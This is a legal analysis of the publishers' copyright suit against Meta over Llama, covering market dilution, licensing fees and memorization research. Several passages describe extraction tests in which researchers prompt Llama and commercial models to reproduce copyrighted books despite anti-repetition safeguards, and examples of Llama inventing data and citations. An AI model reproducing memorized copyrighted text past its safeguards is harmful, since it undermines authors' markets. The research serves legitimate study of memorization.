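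Suppose that people used Llama to write one-fifth of the AI-written guides. If each guide does equal damage, Llama's share of the relevant 1,500-copy loss is 300 copies. Meta would prefer that number. Authors Alliance doubted in 2025 that anyone could isolate the effect of one company's model. But the fourth factor also covers the effect of widespread conduct "of the sort" the defendant engaged in, so Hachette can argue that all 1,500 lost copies should count. Llama's share might also matter less for damages, because the publishers can choose statutory damages over their actual losses.

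The publishers would still need evidence about Llama in particular. Chhabria pointed out that a company could configure a model so that it cannot write anything as long as a book, in which case books written with other models would prove little about that model. It may also be hard to find out how often people use Llama to write books, because anyone can download the models and run them on another computer, where Meta would not necessarily see the output.

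Chhabria also left unclear, perhaps unintentionally, which books the comparison should exclude from training. When he explained the comparison, he described a world in which models weren't trained on copyrighted books in general. But when he listed the gaps in the authors' evidence, he asked about a world in which developers could not copy "those books," apparently meaning the thirteen plaintiffs' own. If Meta had left out only Hachette's guide, Llama would write almost as well, and the loss would be close to zero, as it would be for nearly any single book. The rule about widespread conduct favors excluding copyrighted books in general, and the market dilution theory could hardly work otherwise.

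The middle row of the table is the hardest to estimate. If models can learn most of what a park guide needs from free websites, perhaps Hachette would sell 7,200 copies even if no company had trained on copyrighted books. The relevant loss would then be only 200 of the 3,000 sales Hachette lost to AI. This could be a problem for the publishers, because the informational books that Chhabria thought were among the easiest for AI to replace may also be the ones for which training on copyrighted text makes the least difference. The quality of the prose matters more in a romance novel, so training on other novels probably matters more too.

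### What the sales data show

Two months after the publishers sued, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) released *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a study with the kind of sales data that the Kadrey authors lacked. It covers 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers, who include Columbia copyright professor Jane Ginsburg, ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector called Pangram and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its passages.

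Such books made up 20% of the sample but only about 12% of sales around the time of their release. But their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the spring of 2026. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. None of the books in the sample disclosed whether it contained AI text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasize that the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The gap is less striking than it sounds because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it started nearly empty and then filled with older titles, many presumably past their peak sales. The researchers made a better comparison using each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. For books with no detected AI text, revenue per title fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight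 genres. It rose 35% in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text also appeared latest and was least common.

That pattern is consistent with dilution but does not prove it. As the researchers acknowledge, genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The group of authors who avoid AI may also have changed between 2023 and 2025, though this probably does not explain the fall. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) discusses a study that found authors with weak past sales were much more likely to adopt AI tools. If so, their leaving the group should have raised the average revenue of those who remained.

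The rest of the study that Conversable Economist discusses is more favorable to Meta. It found that the share of new books with detected AI use passed 60% during 2025, but that most of these books attracted very few readers and that the number and quality of human-written books had held steady. Meta could argue that the incentive to write, which copyright exists to preserve, has therefore survived. The publishers could answer that authors may keep writing for some time after their income drops. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, notes that *The New York Times* illustrated the Chakrabarty study with the example of Jess Michaels, a self-published author who reports that her sales fell sharply as ChatGPT improved.

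Meta will have obvious grounds to question the Chakrabarty study if the publishers use it. The sales data came from an unnamed "Big Five" trade publisher, a group that includes Hachette and Macmillan. The study covers genre fiction sold as e-books, so it provides no evidence on textbooks or medical journals and little on travel guides. Even for romance, it measures losses among self-published authors, not among the trade publishers' own titles. Hachette does have direct experience of the problem. It canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found that the book was largely AI-generated.

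The study also does not identify which models wrote the books, and it only briefly addresses whether training on copyrighted books made the difference. To look for traces of such training, the researchers searched for phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with about 38% for the 50 top-earning books without any. This suggests the models absorbed language from books as well as websites. But the gap is modest, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say the measure cannot show copying of any particular title.

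Experiments with fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, come closer to the comparison Chhabria wants. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that AI writing reached an expert level after fine-tuning on high-quality books, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* found that readers preferred such a model's writing to that of expert human writers. This supports Chhabria's assumption that books make models better writers. However, books probably influence a model more in fine-tuning than when they are mixed into terabytes of web pages, as they were for Llama. The publishers would need an expert to compare versions of Llama, or of a similar model, trained with and without copyrighted books.

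### Is it just competition?

Even perfect evidence of dilution would not help the publishers before a judge who thinks dilution is irrelevant, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the plaintiffs' argument to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. He did not think the Copyright Act was concerned with that kind of competition.

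Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because no schoolchild can produce countless books in almost no time. This is true but incomplete. If copyright law allows one competing book that copies nothing, it is not obvious why it shouldn't allow a million. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* gives a better reply to a similar remark by Alsup about a person who memorizes modern classics: "humans read; AI systems copy." A child who reads a library book makes no copy that needs excusing, whereas Meta made copies and is asking the court to excuse them.

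The same distinction answers part of the broader objection that copyright does not protect anyone from competition. The economist Wayne Brough made that objection in R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (December 3, 2026), under the heading "Competition Is Not Infringement." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court hearing the combined suits against OpenAI that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the alleged infringement is the copying that made the competing books possible, that nobody is asking to hold AI companies liable for the books themselves, and that lost sales matter only to whether the copying was fair use.

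But this reply oddly implies that if two romance novelists lost the same number of readers to AI-written books, only the one whose novel Meta copied could sue. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the other's loss is plain competition, which copyright does not cover. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls individual rights "a poor fit" for speculative collective harms of this kind. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, which leaves the publishers some room to argue their case.

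*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that existing cases "flatly reject" the idea that this sort of competition counts against fair use. It cites *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), one of the two console cases that Meta relied on in Kadrey. The Ninth Circuit called Connectix's program for playing PlayStation games on a computer a legitimate competitor and said that some economic loss to Sony "does not compel a finding of no fair use." Chhabria distinguished the case because Connectix's product, unlike a language model, did not benefit from the creative expression in the copied work. The quotation is also narrower than the paper suggests, because a loss that does not compel a ruling against the copier may still count against it, particularly if the loss is large.

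The theory also faces a First Amendment objection. An author featured in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New paper copyright dilution based on wholly non infringing expression is unconstitutional* (2026) argues that it discriminates by viewpoint because it penalizes lawful writing only when people wrote it with AI. This seems a stretch, since under Chhabria's approach nobody has to stop publishing AI-written books, and AI companies would ordinarily pay for the works they train on.

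### Where courts and the government stand

The federal government has taken both sides on dilution. On September 1, 2026, more than a year after the Copyright Office's report, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting fair use in the OpenAI litigation before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. It called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Sag (2026) says in the title of a blog post on the filing, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, that the department "mostly gets it right." Judge Stein doesn't have to defer to the department.

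Outside groups then sent him 56 briefs, 29 supporting the copyright owners and 19 supporting the AI companies. At least 44 discussed dilution, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), written for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the theory. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the models improved, writers of genre fiction would worry more about "us substituting for them on Amazon." A similar message from inside Meta would help the publishers show that the company expected people to use Llama to write competing books.

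Copyright owners also won an appeal that fall. On September 29, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that ROSS, a legal research company, had no fair use defense for training its AI on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, drew a broad lesson from the ruling. But the court described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case." ROSS used the summaries for a very similar purpose to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly. That kind of competition is a different harm from large numbers of books written by a general-purpose model's users.

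Judge Eumi Lee may address dilution in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, filed a brief in that case with two other groups, arguing that the dilution theory rests on a misreading of fair use. At the October hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of AI outputs were at issue.

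## Lost licensing fees

The publishers also claim a loss that does not depend on book sales. Other AI companies pay for licenses to train on text, and Meta took the text without one. In *Elsevier Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, they allege that in doing so Meta "usurped the licensing market for AI training materials." The *Kadrey* plaintiffs relied mainly on the same theory, which Judge Chhabria rejected as a matter of law. The publishers therefore need either a court that disagrees with him or a reason why his rule does not cover them.

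### Why the argument is circular

Suppose a critic quotes four lines of a poem in a review without paying, and the poet usually charges $50 for permission to quote. The poet has lost $50 only if the critic needed permission, which the critic did not need if the quotation was fair use. A judge who counts the $50 as harm when deciding whether the quotation was fair use has therefore already assumed that it was not. The lost-fee argument would also work in every fair use case, because an owner can always say that it would have sold permission for whatever the defendant did.

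Unlike a lost licensing fee, a lost sale is a loss whether or not the law required permission. An example is when the critic reprints the whole poem and readers stop buying the poet's book.

In Kadrey, the two sides argued at length over whether a market for licensing trade books to AI companies existed or was likely to develop. Chhabria ruled that the answer made no difference, because the authors were not "legally entitled to monopolize" that market. He relied on *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), a Ninth Circuit case about a school choir's use of a song, and noted that the Supreme Court had also warned of the "danger of circularity." According to Levi and colleagues, Judge Alsup rejected the licensing theory in Bartz too.

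Chhabria's rule excludes only fees for using a work "for a transformative purpose," and he had already found that training Llama was highly transformative. If a court found that some of Meta's copying was not transformative, the rule would not exclude fees for that copying.

Judge Chhabria predicted that AI companies will generally have to pay for licenses, even though he refused to count the lost fees as market harm. In his view, a company has to pay because it has lost on fair use for some other reason, such as market dilution, and the unpaid fee cannot itself be a reason to reject fair use.

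### The photocopying case

The main authority on the other side is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their files. The court examined eight articles that one scientist had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*, which Elsevier now publishes. The publishers had only weak evidence of lost subscriptions. But they sold permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees for many publishers, and the court counted the fees Texaco had not paid as a loss.

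The Second Circuit recognized the danger of circularity and tried to avoid it by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." The majority thought that copying without payment is less fair when there is an easy way to pay, and that this reasoning is circular only if the chance to pay decides the case by itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought the reasoning was still circular, since a market for photocopying licenses depended on courts ruling that photocopying required a license.

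This case is more useful to Elsevier than to the other four publishers. Elsevier also alleges that a large company copied journal articles without paying. The Copyright Clearance Center now offers collective licenses for AI systems, so companies can again pay in one place, at least for some uses. Journal publishers also typically hold the rights to their articles, whereas Chhabria found that individual authors usually hold the right to license trade books for AI training. If that is true of Hachette's novels, some of the lost fees would belong to the novelists.

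But Texaco's scientists copied the articles to consult them, which is what journals are for, and the Second Circuit did not consider that transformative. The same court drew this distinction in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), which Chhabria cited. A publisher had printed small images of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The posters' owner had a licensing business and was willing to license these images, but the court held that the owner's lost fees did not count because the use was transformative. So even if the publishers could rely on Second Circuit law after the transfer to California, *Texaco* would help Elsevier only if the court first found that Meta's use was not transformative.

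Elsevier's claim about the earliest copies is also harder to support because Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and most AI licensing deals. But *Texaco* covers markets that are likely to develop, and Meta was still downloading pirated books in 2024.

### What publishers argued in 2025

Publishers had put this argument to Chhabria before he ruled. The Association of American Publishers (2025), the industry's national trade group, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Kadrey on April 11, 2025, disputing Meta's claim that "no such market exists" for licensing text to AI companies. The brief listed 66 licensing deals. Most were with newspapers, magazines and news agencies, but seven involved book or journal publishers: five with Wiley, one with Taylor & Francis and one with HarperCollins. The list included none of the five publishers now suing.

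The Association of American Publishers relied on *Texaco* to argue that a licensing market can count even when the technology is new. It also said Meta's own reasoning was circular because Meta treated the word "transformative" as a reason not to investigate what the copying did to the market.

This objection is weak because Chhabria did not end his inquiry when he found the use transformative. He still considered other kinds of market harm, and his rule excludes only the licensing fee for the disputed use.

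The scientific publishers' association, STM, filed a separate brief the same day. Its counsel included Oppenheim + Zebrak, the law firm that now represents the publishers in their own suit. STM's *Brief of the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers* (2025) was mostly about piracy, not lost fees. In it, STM named Elsevier and McGraw Hill as members and asked Chhabria to weigh the harm from Meta's failure to buy licenses separately from the harm Meta did by fostering piracy.

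STM acknowledged that failure to get a license has generally not decided fair use cases, but it wanted the court to focus on Meta's use of stolen copies, which it considered much worse. The publishers have kept both arguments in their complaint, but the piracy argument avoids the circularity problem. A company that downloads a pirated textbook has avoided buying a copy, and the price of that copy does not depend on whether training requires a license.

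### Meta's talks with publishers

Much of the publishers' licensing argument concerns Meta's actions in early 2023. They allege that between January and April, Meta discussed raising its budget for "dataset licensing" from $17 million to $200 million. It contacted "all the big guys" in publishing, then abruptly stopped in early April, after the question was referred to Zuckerberg. One employee allegedly said that if Meta licensed even a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy."

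In 2025, Chhabria gave a different figure for the same episode, writing that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licensing. Both figures may be right, since one is a single executive's number and the other is a budget that apparently grew over several months. A budget for "datasets" could also cover more than books. Neither figure is an amount that Meta spent or a price that any publisher agreed to.

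The bigger difference is in why the talks failed. In Chhabria's account, Meta found licensing harder than it had expected:

- Publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and no organization licensed those rights collectively for authors.
- Where publishers did hold the rights, they held them for particular regions and not for the whole world.
- Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's messages, and only one proposed a price.

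The publishers leave out these difficulties and emphasize the order to stop. But they also allege, as Chhabria wrote, that Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen already contained most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it. Meta may well have found licensing slow and also noticed that it could get the books for free.

None of this proves that Meta needed a license. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked permission to use the song it parodied, and the owner refused. The Supreme Court did not hold the request against the group, because people sometimes offer to pay to avoid a lawsuit. The messages are more useful for showing that Meta knew it had an alternative, which may matter if the court considers bad faith or whether the infringement was willful.

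The publishers allege that Meta signed four licenses with publishers of African-language books in 2022, for a limited training set. The deals were probably small, but they are hard to reconcile with Meta's argument in Kadrey that AI companies had no economically feasible way to license text. They also show that Meta had licensed books before the employee warned against licensing a single one.

The publishers also cite Meta's later agreements with Fox News, CNN and USA Today, but these are weaker evidence of a market for training on books. Meta announced news deals in December 2025 under the title "Bringing More Real-Time News and Content to Meta AI," which suggests that it was paying to use current news in its chatbot's answers. Reporting current news to users is closer to what a newspaper does than training is, so it may need a license even if training does not.

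### The market in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, AI companies were paying for text. In August, the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) gave an updated survey of the market. It was filed in a suit over Databricks' AI models, before Judge Charles Breyer of the same California court. The largest deal it listed with a stated price was Meta's $150 million agreement with News Corp. Publishers were also reportedly making smaller, six-figure deals through a licensing platform run by the data company Snowflake.

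Academic publishers have also made AI deals. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, signed agreements in 2025 with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Sage announced a partnership with the research search engine Consensus in January 2026, and Princeton University Press joined an AI licensing platform that August. These deals help Elsevier show that AI companies will pay for medical and scientific writing, though some buyers may be licensing it for search and quotation rather than for training models.

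The updated survey did not include any deals by the five publishers suing Meta. The section of their complaint on the licensing market does not name any license they have sold or state how much they have earned from AI companies. They may have confidential agreements, as some publishers on the 2025 list did, but for now their evidence of a market consists of other publishers' deals and Meta's own. The Kadrey plaintiffs were in a similar position, since none of them had licensed a book for AI training or been asked to.

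The Association of American Publishers put the market for training licenses at $7.47 billion and cited a forecast of $52.4 billion within a decade. In 2025 it had cited an estimate of $2.5 billion. The $7.47 billion figure comes from a market research report on AI training datasets of all kinds, including images, video and audio, for customers such as hospitals and banks. American publishers' total revenue was $33.4 billion in 2025, so it would be surprising if AI companies were already spending close to $7 billion on licenses for text.

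The association also had a new answer to the circularity objection, arguing that the problem arises only when a market is theoretical and that the market for AI licensing is real. It said that few authors would license "a lethal parody" of their own work, whereas authors and publishers are eager to sell to AI companies. In April 2026 it had joined the Authors Guild and others in making a similar argument in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

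It also criticized the rulings in Kadrey and Bartz for failing to acknowledge that courts must consider harm to potential markets if copying like the defendant's became widespread. That criticism of Kadrey is unfair. Chhabria stated that test and recognized that unlicensed copying might prevent a licensing market from developing, but he thought the law did not entitle authors to that market.

### The Westlaw ruling

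The Third Circuit's September 2026 ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several possible answers. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. The court held that copyright protected the headnotes and rejected ROSS's fair use defense.

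ROSS's threat to Westlaw's market was unusually clear. Judge Montgomery-Reeves recounted that ROSS ran advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, that its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and that some law firms switched. Westlaw lost those firms as customers, and counting that loss involves no circular reasoning.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further in February 2025 by also counting the effect on a potential market for AI training data. This is close to what the publishers want, but the Third Circuit did not necessarily adopt all of his reasoning when it upheld his judgment. Bibas had also found that ROSS's use was not transformative, so his ruling has the same limit as *Texaco*.

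Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's product was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages from opinions and wrote nothing new. Llama does write new text, which was part of Chhabria's reason for calling its training transformative. The Third Circuit's ruling also does not bind judges in California. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test its reach in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a "disservice to fair use."

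The ruling may help Elsevier most with an argument the publishers make only briefly. They allege that journal publishers sell AI tools built on their own and properly licensed articles, and that people who get convincing scientific answers from Llama will not subscribe to them. Thomson Reuters was in a similar position because it had trained an AI search feature on its own headnotes. If Elsevier could show that hospitals or universities had chosen Meta's AI over an Elsevier product, it would have evidence of lost customers and would not need to rely on lost permission fees. So far the publishers have not identified any such customer.

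### Would more deals help?

More licensing deals cannot solve the circularity problem by themselves. If ten other critics had paid the poet $50, that would prove the poet can sell permission, but not that the eleventh critic needed it. AI companies have reasons to buy a license they might not legally need. It may cost less than a lawsuit, and it can come with clean files, regular updates and a publisher's cooperation. Part of the price is probably for these benefits rather than for permission to train.

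Counting the deals could also discourage companies from making them. The Meta employee who worried about licensing a single book seems to have assumed that a court would treat the license as evidence against Meta. That fear was reasonable under *Texaco*, because each new license makes the market look more workable. Under Chhabria's rule, a company can pay for some books without weakening its defense for the rest. The ruling may therefore have made AI companies less nervous about paying authors, although it deprived authors of an argument in court.

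The deals would matter much more if the publishers persuaded a court that some of Meta's copying was not transformative. They might show that Meta wanted Llama to produce substitutes for textbooks or journal articles, or convince the court to judge the downloads separately from training. Lost fees would then count as they did in *Texaco*, and Meta could no longer say that it had no practical way to pay. If the publishers sought their actual losses, the deals would also help a jury price a license. News Corp's $150 million would be an obvious starting point, although Meta would point out that the deal covered news, not novels or textbooks.

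## Outputs that copy, summarize or imitate particular works

A language model would hurt a book's sales most directly by giving readers its text. Judge Chhabria accepted in Kadrey that this would count as market harm, and the authors could argue it without relying on a theory of dilution or a market for licenses. They lost this point on the facts. After reviewing the experts' tests, Chhabria wrote that Llama "cannot currently be used to read or otherwise meaningfully access" their books.

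The publishers say they have gotten Llama to produce more of this kind of output than the Kadrey plaintiffs did. Their examples include a textbook passage that Llama repeated almost word for word, long summaries of a novel and a journal article, and a sequel to one of Turow's thrillers.

### The tests in Kadrey

Meta had further trained its models not to repeat copyrighted text. Meta's expert tried to get around this with prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data, but no version of Llama produced more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, using the version most prone to repetition. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

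Chhabria sometimes describes the 50 tokens as 50 words and sometimes as 50 words and punctuation marks. Both descriptions slightly overstate the length, because 50 tokens are usually about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a note by Cooper, a Yale computer scientist who studies what models memorize.

Chhabria compared the result with Google Books, which let users see snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book without significant harm to its value. But those snippets were scattered, and the appeals court in that case had warned that a coherent block of the same size "would raise a very different question."

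### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a passage if its parameters encode that passage and not just general patterns of language. Researchers can't look for the passage directly in the parameters, so they usually try to make the model reproduce it, which they call extraction. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

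The length of a match matters because any competent model can finish "once upon a" without having memorized a particular fairy tale. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 10-token endings from Wikipedia. The model reproduced endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. A study that counted every 10-token match as memorization would therefore include many false positives.

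Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated the probability of the correct continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 right is only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

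They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. Text the model has not memorized falls far below that threshold. They checked this with *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Meta trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

The researchers ran the test on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, moving through each book 10 characters at a time. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including works by the Kadrey plaintiffs. One researcher, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

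### Famous books and obscure ones

Most of the models had memorized little of most books. The main exceptions involved Meta's larger models, especially Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. How much of a book the researchers could extract from it, in 50-token pieces, varied enormously:

| Book | Share extracted from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
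| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey | Less than 0.4% |

The results for most books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim* than to those for *Harry Potter*. In one extreme case, though, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B just the start of *Harry Potter*'s first sentence, and it generated nearly the whole 304-page book in order.

Fame seems to matter mainly because people often quote famous books online, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data. *RECAP* (2025) also found that models tended to reproduce copyrighted books more closely when the books had sold more copies. But *Hubble* (2025), which used models trained under controlled conditions, found little difference between popular and unpopular books. Those models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

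The company's training choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba yielded only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Each generation of Llama models generally memorized more than the last. This could help the publishers, whose suit covers several models newer than Llama 3.1.

Tests that require an exact match miss copies with a few small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 36% chance of continuing it exactly or almost exactly. The second number is arguably more relevant to copyright, because a paragraph reproduced with two words changed is still a copying problem for its author.

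### Does the 50-word finding hold up?

For most of the books in Kadrey, it probably does. The researchers extracted almost nothing from the plaintiff David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*, for example. But they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the thirteen plaintiffs. Longer prompts, of up to 800 tokens, revealed more of the book than the standard test did.

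The experts in Kadrey may have missed this because of how they tested. If the authors' expert used the standard test, which stops at 50 tokens, she could not have found a longer match. Llama reproducing all 50 in 60% of tests would then be a sign that it had memorized those passages. The experts may also have tested different versions of the model from Cooper and colleagues, who studied versions that continue a text. Those versions may not have had the extra training that Meta used to prevent repetition.

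Such training is not foolproof. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted large parts of some copyrighted books from commercial models made by four other companies, despite the models' safeguards. Most of their attempts produced far less.

Llama is still not a practical way to read Coates. Someone using the standard test would need half of a book to extract the other half, and might need hundreds of tries for some passages. The 2025 study acknowledges that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." By July 2026, Cooper and colleagues wanted to call a passage extractable only if it was nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. They also found that a model can memorize passages that nobody could realistically extract. Market harm depends more on what people can extract than on what the model has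 memorized.

The publishers will therefore need careful tests of their own books. Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have been asking about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that claimed to recover up to 85–90% of some books from other companies' models after fine-tuning. The study counted matches as short as five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages. A capable model could have rebuilt many short phrases from those summaries. The study found some genuine long passages, including one of about 460 words, but Cooper considers the larger percentages invalid. A defense expert would presumably make the same objections in court.

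### The calculus textbook

None of the publishers' six counts accuses Meta of infringing through Llama's outputs. The publishers cite the outputs as evidence of market harm, and the kind of harm depends on what each output copies. If an output copies protected expression and people use it in place of the original, the harm is ordinary substitution. If it copies only ideas, facts or style, any lost sales would count only if the judge accepts the dilution theory.

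In *Elsevier Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the publishers' clearest example of copied expression is from James Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, a best-selling Cengage textbook. They allege that they gave Llama two short sentences from the book and it continued the section. Stewart introduces functions with four examples: the area of a circle, the world's population, the cost of mailing an envelope, and the movement of the ground in the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Llama allegedly produced all four in the same order and almost the same words. The passage is about 200 words long. If the printed excerpts are continuous, its longest unchanged stretch is about 110 words, roughly three times the length researchers require.

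Nobody can copyright the formula for the area of a circle, and there are few ways to state it. But Stewart chose to illustrate functions with an envelope and an earthquake, and his sentences about them are expression. The example is good evidence that Llama memorized the passage, though not necessarily from a pirated copy of this edition, since the same text may appear in earlier editions or on course websites. Cooper and colleagues found that a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books could still reproduce a few passages from Coates's book, all of them famous quotations such as lines from the Bible.

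The example is weak evidence of lost sales. Two hundred words are a tiny part of a calculus textbook, and no student would skip buying it because of them. The publishers say that Llama "begins reproducing" the section, but they don't say how far it got, which version of Llama they used or how many times they tried. If Llama can supply whole chapters, the harm would be much more serious. The third fair use factor might then also matter more, since Chhabria discounted the amount Meta copied partly because Llama reproduced so little of it.

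The publishers also allege that Meta failed to build effective guardrails against such outputs. In Kadrey, Chhabria thought that Meta's precautions "appear to have been successful." The calculus passage gives the publishers a reason to ask him to re-examine that conclusion.

### Summaries and study guides

Elsevier's example is a philosophical article by C.U.M. Smith on quantum physics and consciousness. When asked for a detailed summary, Llama wrote one 20 times as long as the article's abstract. Abstracts are very short, so the comparison sounds worse than it is. A summary can freely report a scholar's ideas, so how much of the article's wording Llama used matters more than the summary's length. The publishers don't quote any copied wording.

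This summary also wrongly suggested that Smith defended a theory he actually called a "shipwreck." The publishers argue that most readers wouldn't notice the mistake and might still use the summary in place of the article. That is possible, but a researcher who needs to know what Smith thought would still have to read him. The mistake also makes it less likely that Llama was drawing on a memorized copy.

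The novel is a better example for the publishers. They, or someone acting for them, told Llama that the user had no time to read or buy V.E. Schwab's *A Darker Shade of Magic* before a book club meeting and asked for a part-by-part outline. Llama allegedly retold the plot in detail and included "significant quotations." Schwab invented those events, so a close retelling can take protected expression even in new words. The prompt also describes an obvious way to lose a sale, but the publishers don't identify a real reader who did this. Some people who use such outlines would never have bought the book, as with printed study guides.

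McGraw Hill's example involves another exclusive right, the right to prepare derivative works such as translations, abridgments and sequels. Llama wrote a study guide to Stephen Lucas's *The Art of Public Speaking*, with summaries and tips for the requested chapters. The publishers say the guide followed Lucas's choice and order of topics and copied some of his expression. Copyright may give some protection to his choice and arrangement of material, but it does not protect his teaching methods, and many public speaking courses probably cover similar topics in a similar order. It is hard to tell how much the guide copied from the book without seeing the guide's text.

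The harm is easier to see here than with the Smith article. Students buy study guides, and a free one could replace a guide sold by McGraw Hill. It is less clear that a free guide would replace the textbook, since a companion guide is most useful to someone who has the book.

### Imitations and a sequel

When asked to imitate the opening of Sylvia Day's *One With You*, a Macmillan romance, Llama wrote a chapter narrated by Day's heroine, Eva, about returning to her husband, Gideon Cross. The publishers also compare individual sentences. Day's Eva feels her "synapses frying" at the sight of him, while Llama's Eva feels her skin "prickle with awareness." These sentences express the same idea in different words, but that idea is common in romance novels, and a wealthy, commanding husband in a New York penthouse is also fairly standard. Macmillan's better argument is that Llama used Day's named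 characters and their particular relationship.

Llama also wrote a fake version of an Elsevier article about icariin, a plant compound, and cartilage cells. The publishers say it copied the article's organization and the way the researchers described their purpose and methods. But scientific papers follow a common format. Llama also invented the data and some of the citations, and invented data is useless to a scientist looking for the real results. The publishers' concern about medical misinformation is reasonable, but copyright is not designed to deal with it.

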